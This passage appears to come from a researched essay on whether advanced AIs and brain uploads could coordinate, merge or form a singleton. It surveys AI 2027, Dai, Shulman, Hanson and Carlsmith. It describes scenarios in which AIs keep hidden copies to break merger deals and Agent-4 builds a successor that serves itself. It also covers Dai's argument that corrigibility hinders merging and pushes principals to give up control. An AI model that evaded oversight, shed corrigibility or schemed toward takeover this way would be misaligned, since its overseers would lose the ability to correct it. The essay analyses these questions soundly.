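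This agreement is harder to set up than the one in *AI 2027*. It takes nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1, and in the meantime inspectors have to shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Even then, the AIs aren't certain that they have given Consensus-1 the goals they intended. But the agreement works. Humans survive and settle other galaxies, though they lose three quarters of space for ever.

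The AIs can make and keep agreements in both stories. Humans do better in the later one because an AI that represents some of them takes part in the negotiations and has enough power to make war unattractive. The AIs' goals and the balance of power are assumptions in both stories, so the endings are not evidence about which situation is more likely.

### Can an AI's goals be separated from the rest of it?

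Averaging two AIs' goals is simple if each AI has a formula that scores every outcome. Neural networks contain no such readable formula. A network's goals may be spread through the same parts that store its knowledge and skills, and they may vary with the situation.

Two AIs might be able to merge without writing their goals down. If each could find the part of its network that evaluates outcomes, a new AI could use both parts and maximise a weighted average of their outputs. The two AIs would still need to understand the parts well enough to agree on weights. If only some AIs had goals that could be separated out in this way, those AIs might also outcompete the rest by merging, but only if they were about as capable in other ways.

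In *AI 2027*, Agent-4, the predecessor of Agent-5, gets past the difficulty with a breakthrough. It starts out with a mass of conflicting drives, but learns how its own network works and rewrites much of it as readable code. It still can't decide which drives are its real goals, so it gives Agent-5 the simpler goal of keeping the world safe for Agent-4. AIs that didn't fully understand themselves could take a similar shortcut by building a successor that guaranteed each of them a share of resources. That successor would be closer to the later Consensus-1 than to Dai's merger.

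Even a merger requires an AI to trust its successor. Gatlen argues in *AI 2027 Response* that Agent-4 might refuse to build Agent-5 without strong guarantees that Agent-5 would share its goals, and also expects cooperation between AIs to be difficult. In a merger, both parent AIs risk creating a successor that doesn't share their goals, and neither would remain to correct the mistake.

### Hidden copies and unfamiliar minds

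Humans have bodies, which makes it hard for them to hide from the police or act anonymously. An AI that agreed to a merger could hand over its assets in public but keep a copy of itself on another server. The copy might believe that it never agreed to anything, or might simply break the agreement. Both sides therefore have to check the successor's code and make sure that no copies of the original AIs remain.

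A copy without much hardware would be weak at first, and the merged AI would control most of the world's computers and could search for the copy. This is a good reply if the search is thorough and computing power decides who wins. It is weaker if a small group with a new weapon could do great damage, because the copy could wait for years.

AIs could also vary much more than humans in what they want and how they think, and may have less in common to build an agreement on. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) study a mathematical version of this problem in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent each agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes it favours more. To combine agents, they raise each agent's probabilities to a power set by its weight, multiply the results together for each outcome,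 and rescale them to add up to 1. An agent benefits from joining if its average score, by its own standards, is better under the combined probabilities than under its own.

Suppose A and B each give 90 per cent to the same favourite outcome. A gives 8 per cent to a second outcome and 2 per cent to a third, while B does the reverse. With equal weights, the combination gives about 92 per cent to the shared favourite and 4 per cent to each of the others, and both agents score slightly better than before. But Lee and colleagues prove that two different agents cannot both gain when there are only two outcomes. Even with more outcomes, some groups have no choice of weights that benefits everyone.

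Lee and colleagues developed this theory to describe competing tendencies inside a single network, and their test is stricter than the one rival AIs would apply. It compares joining a group with getting the agent's own preferred probabilities, as if nobody else could interfere. Two AIs with almost nothing in common could fail that test and still prefer merging to fighting a war.

A wider range of possible minds also includes minds that are unusually good at cooperating. Developers might look for them, and competition might favour them if they can recognise and exclude partners that take the benefits without contributing. So variety could make two randomly chosen AIs less compatible but make it more likely that some compatible group exists.

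### Would merging happen suddenly?

Present-day AIs cannot merge in the way Dai described, and their ability to coordinate may improve gradually. They might first become somewhat better than human companies at making contracts, then run joint projects, and only much later combine their goals. If so, people could see power becoming concentrated and stop the process before it went too far. People might also hand over control of the world while AIs were only modestly better than humans at coordinating, and so never face a perfectly united group of AIs while humans were still in charge.

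This is a strong objection to stories in which many independent AIs suddenly become one. It doesn't refute Dai's conclusion about where the process ends, since gradual improvement could still lead to a singleton. The objection also depends on people being able to see what is happening. In *AI 2027*, governments watch the merger and welcome it as a peace treaty. And if humans have already handed over control, the fact that the AIs were not united beforehand protects humans only if they kept some influence afterwards.

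### Human control as an obstacle to merging

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai pointed out a disadvantage of keeping AIs under human control. Alignment researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets humans shut it down or change how it works. Dai argued that a corrigible AI seems unable to merge with one that isn't corrigible, or that is corrigible in a different way.

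Suppose A is corrigible and B is not. If A's principals keep the power to shut down the merged AI or rewrite its goals, B's share of the compromise depends on their goodwill. For example, if merging is worth 6 to B, staying independent is worth 5, and a shutdown would leave it with nothing, B should refuse to merge once it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 1 in 6. If A's principals give up that power, B can safely join, but they can no longer correct a mistake.

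The problem is less severe if both AIs are corrigible. For instance, two governments could agree that the merged AI will accept changes only when both approve, although they would have to decide what happens if only one wants to shut it down. The humans would be bargaining over control, much as Critch and Russell's two countries do.

A corrigible AI can also make deals without merging. Elara-3 reports the other AIs' offer to the White House and gets its approval, and the agreement still holds. But if merging is much more efficient than trading, AIs that humans can control will be at a disadvantage against merged groups, and their principals will be under pressure to give up control, much as the boards in Critch's story gave up their check-ins. Principals might also feel pressure to give their AIs simple, fixed goals that are easy to combine with other AIs' goals, before working out what they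 themselves want.

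## Uploads and groups of copied minds

Copies of one upload start with the same goals, so they don't have to find a compromise as two rival AIs would if they wanted to merge. They also start with human values and social instincts, which an AI built from scratch may lack. But an upload is a file, and whoever controls it can copy it, pause it, change its speed, restore an earlier version or keep only the versions that do the most work. Uploads managed this way could form groups far more united than any human organisation, but they might also stop being recognisably human.

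Nobody has uploaded even a fly yet. Tom's Hardware, in *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system of adult male fruit fly*, reported a map of over 166,000 neurons (a human brain has about 86 billion). But Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that such a map shows how many connections link the neurons, not how strong or fast they are.

### Why competition might favour self-sacrifice

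In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour groups of related uploads whose members are willing to let the group delete them. A company could save an upload when it was rested and focused, run a copy for an hour's work, then delete that copy and start a fresh one for the next job. Shulman thought this might increase output severalfold on short tasks, because no copy would work while tired.

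Even a smaller advantage could determine which uploads survive. In a hypothetical example, the hardware for one upload costs $10 a day. An ordinary upload needs rest and does 10 productive hours of work a day, so it has to earn at least $1 an hour. A superorganism that replaces tired copies gets 20 productive hours from the same hardware, so it needs only $0.50 an hour. If hourly pay settles between $0.50 and $1, the superorganism makes a profit while ordinary uploads can't afford to keep running.

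To protect that profit, the members have to stop copying themselves before pay falls to 0.5. A group with shared values could do this without patents or courts. It could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the most productive and delete the rest.

Few people may want to live like this, but employers would need only a few whom they could copy. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive if a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. An upload with this view might think that being deleted and replaced by a copy saved the night before is no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might regard deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as some soldiers do.

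Even a selfish upload has a reason to make its copies unselfish toward each other. Suppose it is about to split into two copies and cares equally about both. If one copy will later be able to give up 2 units of well-being so that the other gains 3, the original wants it to do so, but a selfish copy would refuse. The original would therefore choose training that makes its copies care about each other.

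### Resets, inspectors and war

Copying also makes loyalty easier to check. An organisation could put one copy through staged temptations, watch how its software responds, and learn how every other copy of the same saved state is likely to behave. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), a book forecasting a world run by uploads, adds that uploads might agree to occasional tests that they can't distinguish from reality. An upload in an unusual situation would then suspect a test and behave well.

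Copies' values may change as they gain experience, so Shulman's superorganisms would replace them with fresh copies after a short time. A government could staff its army, civil service and police with billions of copies of one trusted saved mind, none of which would run long enough to develop different values.

Two governments that distrusted each other could use the same method to police a treaty. Shulman proposed joint inspection teams containing copies from both sides. The inspectors would run inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering. All of them would see the same sensor data, and any of them could raise the alarm. They could send only short, public messages, and the governments would regularly reset them to a saved state. Inspectors could therefore see military secrets without passing them to their own governments. Shulman thought such teams could eventually unite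 many superorganisms into a singleton.

But members who don't fear deletion may also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its rival with a first strike but would lose 90 per cent of its inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, whereas a superorganism could replace its lost members once it had built new hardware from the spoils.

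In Fearon's model, this makes peace more fragile, because the less the sides mind their losses, the less they can disagree about the odds and still reach a deal. If A and B each counted their losses from fighting over the energy site as 0.1 instead of 1, the largest disagreement that still allowed a deal would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. Superorganisms might be better than other agents at checking that a treaty is being followed, but they would have less reason to want one.

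### What the outcome depends on

Shulman concluded that superorganisms would make a singleton more likely. A singleton could impose bad values permanently, but it could also end a competition that was eroding human values. Copies of a loyal official could watch every resident, either to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to maintain a permanent tyranny.

A good outcome for humans depends on which uploads unite first, and when. Shulman recommended selecting, testing and training early uploads for benevolence, in the hope that they would form superorganisms and then a singleton while their values were still close to human ones. They would have to form the singleton before spreading through space, because distance would make it unworkable.

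If uploads unite only after a period of competition, those that remain may have values that humans would find worthless. An edit to an upload's software might raise productivity but carry some risk of insanity or changed values, and groups that refused it would fall behind. A country could ban such edits but might not be able to keep the ban for long. For example, if its economy doubled every eight weeks while an unregulated rival that started at the same size doubled every four, the rival's economy would be eight times as large after 24 weeks.

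Humans would have the most influence at the start, when they choose whom to upload. After that, the outcome would depend increasingly on the uploads.

### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubted two separate claims, that evolution in general leads to superorganisms and that uploads are especially suited to forming them.

Hanson disputed the general claim, observing that successful species and organisations often share values closely on a small scale, as in a brain or a team, but much less on a large one, as in a nation. Sharing values also doesn't ensure good coordination. Two copies who both want to finish a bridge can still order the same steel twice. And when parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may drift apart, and finding and correcting every difference could take a lot of work. Even if shared values are worth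 the effort, Hanson expected them to produce somewhat larger groups, not a single worldwide group.

If a group of uploads keeps restarting everyone from one saved mind, it loses most of what its members learn. If it lets them specialise, it may be unable to recombine their skills in one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at every job than the specialist in that job. Evolution has already adapted human minds to loyal teams, and Hanson suspected that going further and selecting uploads for extreme loyalty would make them less mentally agile.

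Hanson also thought property rights and contracts could provide most of the same benefits more cheaply. Before copying itself, an upload could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Uploads would need property rights anyway, to stop unrelated uploads from robbing or enslaving them, and extending those rights to dealings between copies would cost little.

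This is a strong argument against an economy run by one superorganism, where innovation matters and jobs vary. It is weaker against Shulman's inspectors and police, who do similar work for short periods, so resetting them loses less useful learning. A government also doesn't need its whole population to share its values if it can trust the people who guard its weapons. Hanson himself accepts in his book that strong central rulers would be more feasible among uploads, partly because rulers could put short-lived copies of themselves in positions of trust.

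### A world of competing clans

Hanson's alternative to the superorganism is the clan, a group of all the copies of one original human. In *The Age of Em*, most wages go to about 1,000 clans copied from extremely capable people. Most of their members are "spurs", which begin work with a full set of memories and end or retire within a day. Employers can always make another copy of a good worker, so nearly all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an upload.

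Uploads who disliked low wages could try to agree to make fewer copies, but the agreement would have to bind every clan with competitive workers. If one clan forbade its members to accept low pay, other clans could take their jobs. Hanson thinks a worldwide limit on copying would need surveillance that is hard to manage. A reader on Overcoming Bias questioned whether agreements would hold even within a clan, arguing that a copy facing deletion would gladly undercut its relatives. Hanson is less troubled by low wages than most critics because he expects uploads to live in comfortable virtual worlds without hunger or pain, and many to descend from people who love their work.

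Clan members trust one another more than families or identical twins do today, but this doesn't make relations between clans peaceful. Hanson expects clans to favour their own members so strongly that firms need strict rules against it. Shifting coalitions of clans may dominate politics and waste much effort on lobbying, and war remains possible.

But copying would give rival clans a new way to handle secrets. Suppose one upload has a secret that would persuade another to accept a deal. Each sends a copy of itself into a sealed computer, which Hanson calls a "safe". The first upload's copy explains the secret, and the second upload's copy sends back only a yes or a no. The second upload learns that it would accept the deal if it knew the secret, without learning the secret itself. The method works only if nobody can break into the safe and a better talker can't fool the copy hearing the secret.

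Hanson gives this exact scenario a chance of much less than one in a thousand, according to a passage quoted in *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, but expects it to be a useful guide to many similar ones. He assumed that when uploads arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability. That now looks unlikely, because AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation. Uploads would probably enter an economy already full of highly capable AIs, and might not be its cheapest workers. Much of the argument about loyalty and resets would still apply, because AIs are also software.

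### Humans as retirees

Biological humans can't earn wages in Hanson's world, but they begin by owning everything. In the book's scenario, the economy doubles every month, so it grows about 4,100-fold (2¹²) in a year. If the human share of wealth fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent over that year, humans would still be about 41 times richer in total. That would not help people who owned nothing. In an interview with MIT IDE, Hanson advised that everyone should have assets or insurance before uploads arrive.

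Hanson compares humans in a world of uploads to today's retirees. Workers rarely rob retirees, partly because of personal ties and partly because it would threaten the laws and markets everyone relies on. Uploads might respect human property for similar reasons, especially since retired uploads would be vulnerable too.

The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) objected that uploads live too fast for this to be reassuring. If each generation of uploads has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, and 100 generations pass in one human year, the chance that humans keep their property for the year is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. At Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, only 40 generations would pass, and the chance would be about 82 per cent. The 0.5 per cent is a guess, and the risk might fall as institutions mature. But a legal order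 that seems secure to uploads for centuries could still last only a short time for humans. In the same review, Caplan argued that employers would select uploads for docility, which would make them no serious threat.

Better coordination among the clans could weaken the protection Hanson describes. If one clan robbed humans by itself, it would alarm every other property owner. But if all the clans could bind themselves to take only human property, none of them would need to fear being next, and they could make something close to the shut-out deal.

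### How copies grow apart

Two new copies of the same mind probably agree about politics and morality, but each may still want money for itself. Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, raises the hardest case, a short-lived copy that doesn't want to be deleted. Hanson doesn't expect such copies to resist, and they would have little time or computing power to rebel. But a person who calmly accepts deletion in advance may feel differently on discovering that they are the copy to be deleted.

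Experience then makes the copies differ more. If one copy manages a bank and the other works for its regulator, they learn different facts and make different friends. If each owns property, a change in the law may enrich one and ruin the other. Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop their own cultures quickly, and he expects clans to keep their members from competing or arguing with each other.

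In the race game, copies would cooperate without a treaty if each valued the other's payoff more than half as much as its own. Suppose A and B are copies, and each adds *w* times the other's payoff to its own. If B restrains itself, A gets 3 + 3*w* by doing the same and 4 + *w* by racing. If B races, A gets 1 + 4*w* by restraining itself and 2 + 2*w* by racing. In both cases, restraint is better for A when *w* is above 1/2. New copies that care about each other as much as themselves would have a *w* of 1, so they would restrain themselves without a promise.

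If *w* then fell by 10 per cent a year, it would drop below 1/2 in the seventh year, and the copies would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Copies running at 1,000 times human speed would live through those seven years in less than three days.

Resetting uploads to an earlier state can keep copies from drifting apart, but it erases everything they have experienced since. This matters little for a spur, a short-lived copy that does an hour's work, but a leader needs to remember negotiations and learn from mistakes. The most powerful uploads may therefore be the ones that run longest without a reset and drift furthest from their copies.

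### Joining minds

Copies that had diverged, or uploads of different people, might unite by connecting their brains. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes a link like the 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that connect the two halves of a human brain. With biological brains, this would require enormously difficult surgery. If two uploads ran on the same computer, connecting a neuron in one to a neuron in the other might be much like connecting two neurons within one brain.

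If two uploads' minds were fully connected, each could eventually recall whatever the other knew, and they might come to share a single stream of conscious thought. This would be like two AIs merging, except that nobody would have to write down the minds' goals or calculate a weighted sum of them. Members of a group often leave the work to others because they have private aims besides the shared one. Sotala and Valpola suggest that joining minds could make the private and shared aims the same and, as in a merger of AIs, leave nobody to betray the deal.

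That holds only if the merged minds stay joined. Sotala and Valpola imagine two communists who merge, study communism together and discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. They may then want to separate, and would need to settle who keeps what. An upload that feared losing its identity could send a copy to merge instead, but the original would remain independent, much like the hidden copies that could undermine a merger of AIs.

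Some uploads would also refuse to join because they had their own or other people's secrets to keep. Even those willing to share everything would have trouble trusting each other, since an enemy could build a mind with a hidden flaw and send it to join a rival group. Both sides would have to inspect each other before connecting.

Sotala and Valpola expect minds to join most readily when they can satisfy both sets of preferences with little sacrifice. A mind devoted to Finland's economy might join one devoted to Sweden's, because policies that help one country often help its neighbour. By the same reasoning, a joined mind might keep a wish to protect humans if protecting them took little land and energy. But Sotala and Valpola also argue that a mind that wants only to copy itself has an advantage over one with anything else to protect.

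### Would human empathy survive?

Uploads seem safer than other AIs mainly because they begin as people, so their safety depends heavily on how long they stay humanlike. Selection among them could be extremely strong. Sotala and Valpola point out that if the best worker in a profession were 0.1 per cent better than the next best, every employer might choose to copy the best one. A slight difference in productivity could produce millions of copies of one person and none of another, regardless of how kind either was.

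Editing could change uploads even faster. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Scott Alexander predicted that employers would give uploads the equivalent of powerful stimulants that target particular parts of the brain and have no bodily side effects. He thought employers might also control the parts that produce pleasure, so that workers never wanted to think about anything except their work. Alexander saw almost no interesting difference between such a world and one in which machines trade with each other and no humans remain.

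Hanson answered in *Alexander on Age of Em* that human traits exist because they were useful, and many still are. Breaks make people more productive, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and affection helps colleagues work together. Competition would therefore tend to adapt these traits rather than remove them. *The Age of Em* also assumes that brains are too complex for anyone to redesign freely, and predicts that the traits supporting social life will last longest. But Hanson offered no long-term assurances, and expects the em era to last only a year or two of human time.

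This is a good reason to expect early uploads to keep some empathy for the colleagues they have to work with. It is a much weaker reason to expect empathy for biological humans, who would have no jobs and would live far from the uploads' cities. To an upload running at 1,000 times human speed, a ten-minute conversation with a human would seem to last about a week. Hanson expects uploads to feel gratitude towards humans, but not respect.

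## Competition that an agreement may not stop

Shulman wanted uploads to unite before spreading through space, because distance would make a singleton unworkable. Hanson's model of colonists racing from star to star describes what might happen if uploads or other AIs spread before uniting.

### How a race uses up the stars

Suppose that, in this model, two seeds from each colony at the front survive to found new colonies. One colony could then launch slightly earlier, with fewer resources, and still expect more than one successor. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until each colony averages only one surviving successor and uses everything else for speed.

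Colonists would also devote many resources to protecting their seeds from dust and radiation. If only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a voyage, halving the rate at which seeds fail lets one in a million survive. Colonists would therefore use up to a million times as many resources to make each tougher seed. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

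Colonists who want resources for anything other than faster expansion would all gain from a pact to slow down. For example, civilisations A and B might be competing for 100 galaxies, and either could go faster by burning 40 per cent of every galaxy it reaches.

| | Galaxies A reaches | Left for A to use | Galaxies B reaches | Left for B to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
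| A alone races | 90 | 54 | 10 | 10 |
| B alone races | 10 | 10 | 90 | 54 |
| Both race | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Racing gets A 54 galaxies instead of 50 if B goes slowly, and 30 instead of 10 if B races. Both therefore race and get 30 each, when they could have had 50 each by making and keeping a pact to go slowly.

### An agent that wants the race

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that people often confuse two problems of competition, and that "Meditations on Moloch" does not separate them well enough. One is negative-sum competition, which every participant would like to stop. Carlsmith was fairly hopeful that advanced agents could coordinate to avoid it. The other is that some agents may have an advantage because of what they value. Carlsmith's main example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

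Suppose B is a locust. It reaches 50 galaxies whether both sides go slowly or both race, but it reaches them sooner by racing, so the pact offers it nothing it wants. A's best reply is to race too, which leaves A with 30 galaxies to use. If B also enjoyed building weapons, A couldn't negotiate an end to an arms race either.

A deal may still be possible, depending on what B wants. If B cares about how many galaxies it reaches in the end, A could offer it 60 of the 100 in return for going slowly. B would prefer 60 to 50, and A would prefer 40 to 30, though they would still have to enforce the deal. This offer wouldn't work if B valued speed or the burning itself.

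Carlsmith admitted that it is a little unfair to choose a rival because nobody can bargain with it. Nobody knows whether such agents will exist. But competition could produce them gradually, by favouring agents that treat growth as a goal and not just as a means, much as the companies in the Production Web came to maximise production.

### Copying the winner's strategy

A could also compete just as B does and put its galaxies to better use afterwards. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano considered a world in which humans control 99 per cent of resources and an unaligned AI the other 1 per cent. Humans might hope to end up with at least 99 per cent of the universe. Jessica Taylor's argument for this is that humans could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, all 100 parties should end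 up with equal shares.

This depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, that humans have a counterpart to any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future. The name comes from a mathematical argument that the second player in noughts and crosses can't have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, since an extra move never hurts.

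Humans could have AIs compete on their behalf, just as a parent who is no good at fighting can hire a security guard to protect a child.

Even if the assumption holds, copying a racing rival protects only A's share. A keeps its 50 galaxies but burns 20 galaxies' worth of resources, and it would still need a pact to save those resources.

Carlsmith thought the assumption might well fail in important ways. A can't copy a locust's burning without destroying some of what A wanted to use. A more ordinary rival may be willing to lie and steal when A is not. It may also win by a method that A would find almost as bad as losing, such as running a tyranny. If A has to protect fragile biological humans, a rival can threaten them, and A may have nothing equally vulnerable to threaten in return.

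Caution can also be a disadvantage. A rival that never asks whether its methods cause suffering can act sooner, and one that doesn't care what its successors value can skip the work of checking them. Another difficulty is that humans haven't worked out what they want in the long run, so an AI serving them has to gather influence useful for many purposes, while an AI that wants only paperclips can plan for paperclips from the start.

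None of these disadvantages applies against every rival, because an AI with scruples or vulnerable dependants of its own would face similar limits. The assumption is much more plausible when two patient agents that only want resources compete than when a locust competes with a human society.

### What it costs to keep one's values

Shulman argued in 2012 that good values would be almost no disadvantage in a race to colonise space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations, one that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and one that only wants to expand. The first could expand at nearly full speed and start creating happy lives only after it had arrived at the most distant galaxies it could reach.

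Its probes would need to carry instructions for what to do at the end. But any self-replicating probe would already carry an enormous amount of software and technical data, as well as engines, fuel and shielding. Shulman suggested that the extra instructions might take up a billionth of the probe's storage and slow it by a trillionth. By the time the pure expanders had travelled 10 billion light-years, the others would be 0.01 light-years behind. Random differences, such as the spacing of stars, would matter far more.

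In an endless universe, even a difference of a trillionth would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race can't go on forever. Computers can also compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, which makes the probes' goals much less likely to mutate than an animal's genes.

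Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, partly supports this, concluding that competition selects only weakly against colonists who leave a few members behind to settle. If those settlers can defend their homes, they determine what most of the colonised region is like long after the colonisation front has passed. Hanson gave his whole set of assumptions at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

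Shulman's figure covers the burden of carrying values, but acting on some values also slows a civilisation during the race. If a civilisation's scruples make it grow 1 per cent less than its rival in each generation, it will be about 97 per cent as large as the rival after three generations, but only 37 per cent as large after 100. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's short hops between stars, which allow many generations of selection, with long-range colonisation, which needs only a few.

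Shulman's civilisation would also waste resources at first, because it would have to match its rival's speed. It could burn less as the universe filled up, and would have no reason to burn the last galaxies. This would take foresight and self-control, which may be easier to build into probes than to find in people.

### Whether defence beats attack

Patience benefits a civilisation only if it can keep the galaxies it reaches. If attackers have the advantage, a civilisation that turns from expansion to creating happy lives will soon lose its galaxies to one that doesn't, or will have to spend most of its resources on weapons.

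Hanson assumed that conquest would rarely be worthwhile, because an invader has to send its forces across light-years of space while the defender can draw on all the local resources. But he thought long-range weapons might destroy a settlement with few resources, even if nobody could capture it. Destroying a settlement would gain little for a locust that wanted fuel, but it might help one that was trying to frighten its neighbours.

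In the discussion of Carlsmith's argument, one participant put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, and estimated that ignoring locusts would therefore lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. This is an informal guess about unbuilt technology. A defender's most efficient structures might be too large to dodge an attack. If physics allows someone to trigger a spreading collapse of empty space that destroys everything it reaches, defending a single galaxy would be useless.

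Distance can't protect anyone before the AIs leave Earth. Rival superintelligences would have data centres within easy reach of each other's missiles and possibly on the same networks. The favourable estimates for space barely apply to this period, which might decide who gets to launch probes.

A strong defence also makes bad outcomes harder to correct. If one civilisation filled its galaxies with suffering, its neighbours could not stop it.

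### Agreement may come too late

Hanson thought the outcome would depend on how well our descendants coordinated during a "crucial era" that begins when competitive travel between stars first becomes possible. While the home system is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped expeditions after anyone who leaves without permission. This becomes harder once its growth slows. When enough colonists with different aims are far enough away and still moving fast, no threat or reward from home can influence what happens at the frontier.

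On Earth, AIs might have to reach an agreement sooner. Superintelligences may eventually become good enough at making agreements to end the competition among them, but by then earlier AIs will have designed later ones, perhaps many times over. If AIs that care less about humans are better at seizing resources and building successors, they will become more common before anyone can make a binding agreement.

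Suppose that 90 per cent of the first AIs care about humans, but the rest leave 10 per cent more successors in each generation. After 10 generations, 78 per cent of AIs still care. After 50, only 7 per cent do. A fair compromise among all the AIs would give concern for humans much more weight after 10 generations than after 50, even if the AIs were equally good at bargaining both times. These figures are invented, but they show how much a delay in reaching a compromise could reduce that weight. As Assadi observes, if competition changes what the actors value, a later decision to stop competing preserves the changed values.

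A patient AI that cares about humans could try to avoid this by behaving exactly like its ruthless rivals until an agreement was in place. Such strategy-stealing might preserve the AI's values, but humans would get no help from the AI in the meantime, when they might need it most. The problem would also be smaller if one AI gained a decisive lead early, or if AIs learned to make binding agreements within their first few generations.

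### Kindness that competition produces

In a December 2025 keynote, Millidge gave a more hopeful account of how selection affects values. Millidge argued that competition produced affection because friends help each other survive, and anger because angry people punish cheats. Without competition, in Millidge's view, life mostly drifts at random, with no reason to expect a good result.

Competition also doesn't have to end with a single winner. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and it helps explain why one kind of plankton hasn't replaced all the others. Millidge compares it to politics, where weaker parties band together against a strong one. Similarly, the most powerful AI may still be weaker than all the others combined.

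This suggests that if most AIs want something other than growth, they can agree among themselves to contain a locust that won't sign a pact. Their pact needs only enough members to enforce it. This could work well on Earth, where they can find the locust's factories and cut off its supplies, but much less well once the locust has left at close to the speed of light.

Among Hanson's colonists, intense competition behind the colonization front might also favour cooperative groups, whose members avoid sending seeds to the same star, join forces against predators and keep outsiders out of their territory.

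Humans could be outsiders too, and Millidge accepted in an online discussion of the keynote that cooperation among AIs might not include them. Another participant replied that competition had produced kindness among humans of similar power, but that the way people treat other animals is not encouraging. Critics also distinguished valuing a friend from finding cooperation useful, since an agent that cooperates only because it is useful will stop when it no longer is.

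Humans follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because it is hard to work out when stealing would benefit them. Millidge acknowledged that superintelligences might instead do the calculation every time. They could then have a stable and highly cooperative civilisation without any of the habits that sometimes lead people to be kind to those who can't do anything for them in return.

### Three ways to choose the future

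Assadi identifies three conditions that could keep competition from determining the future. A world government could ban harmful practices that give a competitive advantage. Without one, several powers might coordinate closely enough to enforce similar limits. If they can't, a strong defensive advantage could let each community ignore its competitors and live as it likes. Remote island peoples once had this kind of protection from the spread of farming because farmers couldn't reach them.

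If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions fail, it is at least as likely as all three failing. Assadi gives a formula for this probability but no numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 0.6 chance that no world government forms. If none does, there is a 0.7 chance that strong coordination is also absent. If both are absent, there is a 0.5 chance that defence is not strong enough. The chance that all three conditions fail is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21.

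This is a lower bound because meeting a condition only makes it possible to choose the future. A world government might not use its power well, or might not last. Even one that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time life on Earth has left. The figure also assumes that humans don't go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AIs first. If there were a 20 per cent chance of either, the bound would fall to 0.8 × 0.21, or about 0.17.

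Someone who expects superintelligences to coordinate very well might replace the 0.7 with 0.1, which would reduce the original bound to 0.03. Assadi thinks it is too early to be that confident, because technology might help deception more than transparency.

A 2015 programming contest gives one reason for doubt. Entrants had to hide a flaw in innocent-looking software for an imaginary team of inspectors, who were checking that a country was dismantling its nuclear warheads. The winning program made objects with very little nuclear material pass as warheads, so the country could have kept real ones. AIs that built a machine together to enforce a treaty would have to rule out hidden flaws like this.

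AIs could rely less on such machines if each deposited something valuable with a third party and lost it if it broke the treaty. Assadi cites a similar proposal for climate agreements, in which countries would deposit large sums in advance. Deposits would deter an AI that wants resources for later, but a locust might accept the loss if breaking the treaty let it grow faster.

### The danger of suppressing competition

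A tyrant could also use the controls that would stop a locust. Carlsmith's examples include bans on creating agents with certain values, and limits on reproduction, technology, weapons and space travel. Whoever enforced them would have to stop potential rivals before they became powerful. Carlsmith compared this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

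Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's warning that a worldwide totalitarian state might be unusually stable. Its people would have no freer country to compare it with, and its rulers could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. If AIs enforced the rules, the rulers might not need human soldiers or officials, who could refuse an order.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on how bad unrestrained competition would be. Bostrom has suggested that digital minds might stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete. Carlsmith thought a world of locusts could be valueless or full of suffering, but that this wasn't certain. Locusts would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and fight each other, and such minds might be conscious. Carlsmith still thought the danger was serious enough to justify a good deal of restraint on competition, at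 least where locusts were concerned.

A narrow rule against locusts would still allow many other ways of life. But a locust could hide its goals, so inspectors might need to examine every powerful mind. There may also be no clear point at which an ordinary ambition to grow becomes dangerous.

Regulating launches would be less intrusive than regulating goals. It would also buy time for those who want to think before colonising space, who are otherwise at a disadvantage against those who don't. If launching a seed required a large installation, inspectors could watch the launch sites and leave most minds alone. But Hanson thought a seed might be as small as a grain of pollen, and if launching one didn't take a large installation, inspectors would have to watch almost everyone.

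Timing makes this harder, because a government that acts early can still reach everyone who might leave but knows little about which values are worth protecting. If it waits to learn more, locusts may already be out of reach. A temporary limit on launches would be easier to undo than a permanent rule about what minds may want, if its enforcers could be made to give up their power. An agreement among AIs could include such a safeguard, but humans would benefit only if they had some say in when the limit ended and what replaced it.

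## Whether AIs' own laws would protect humans

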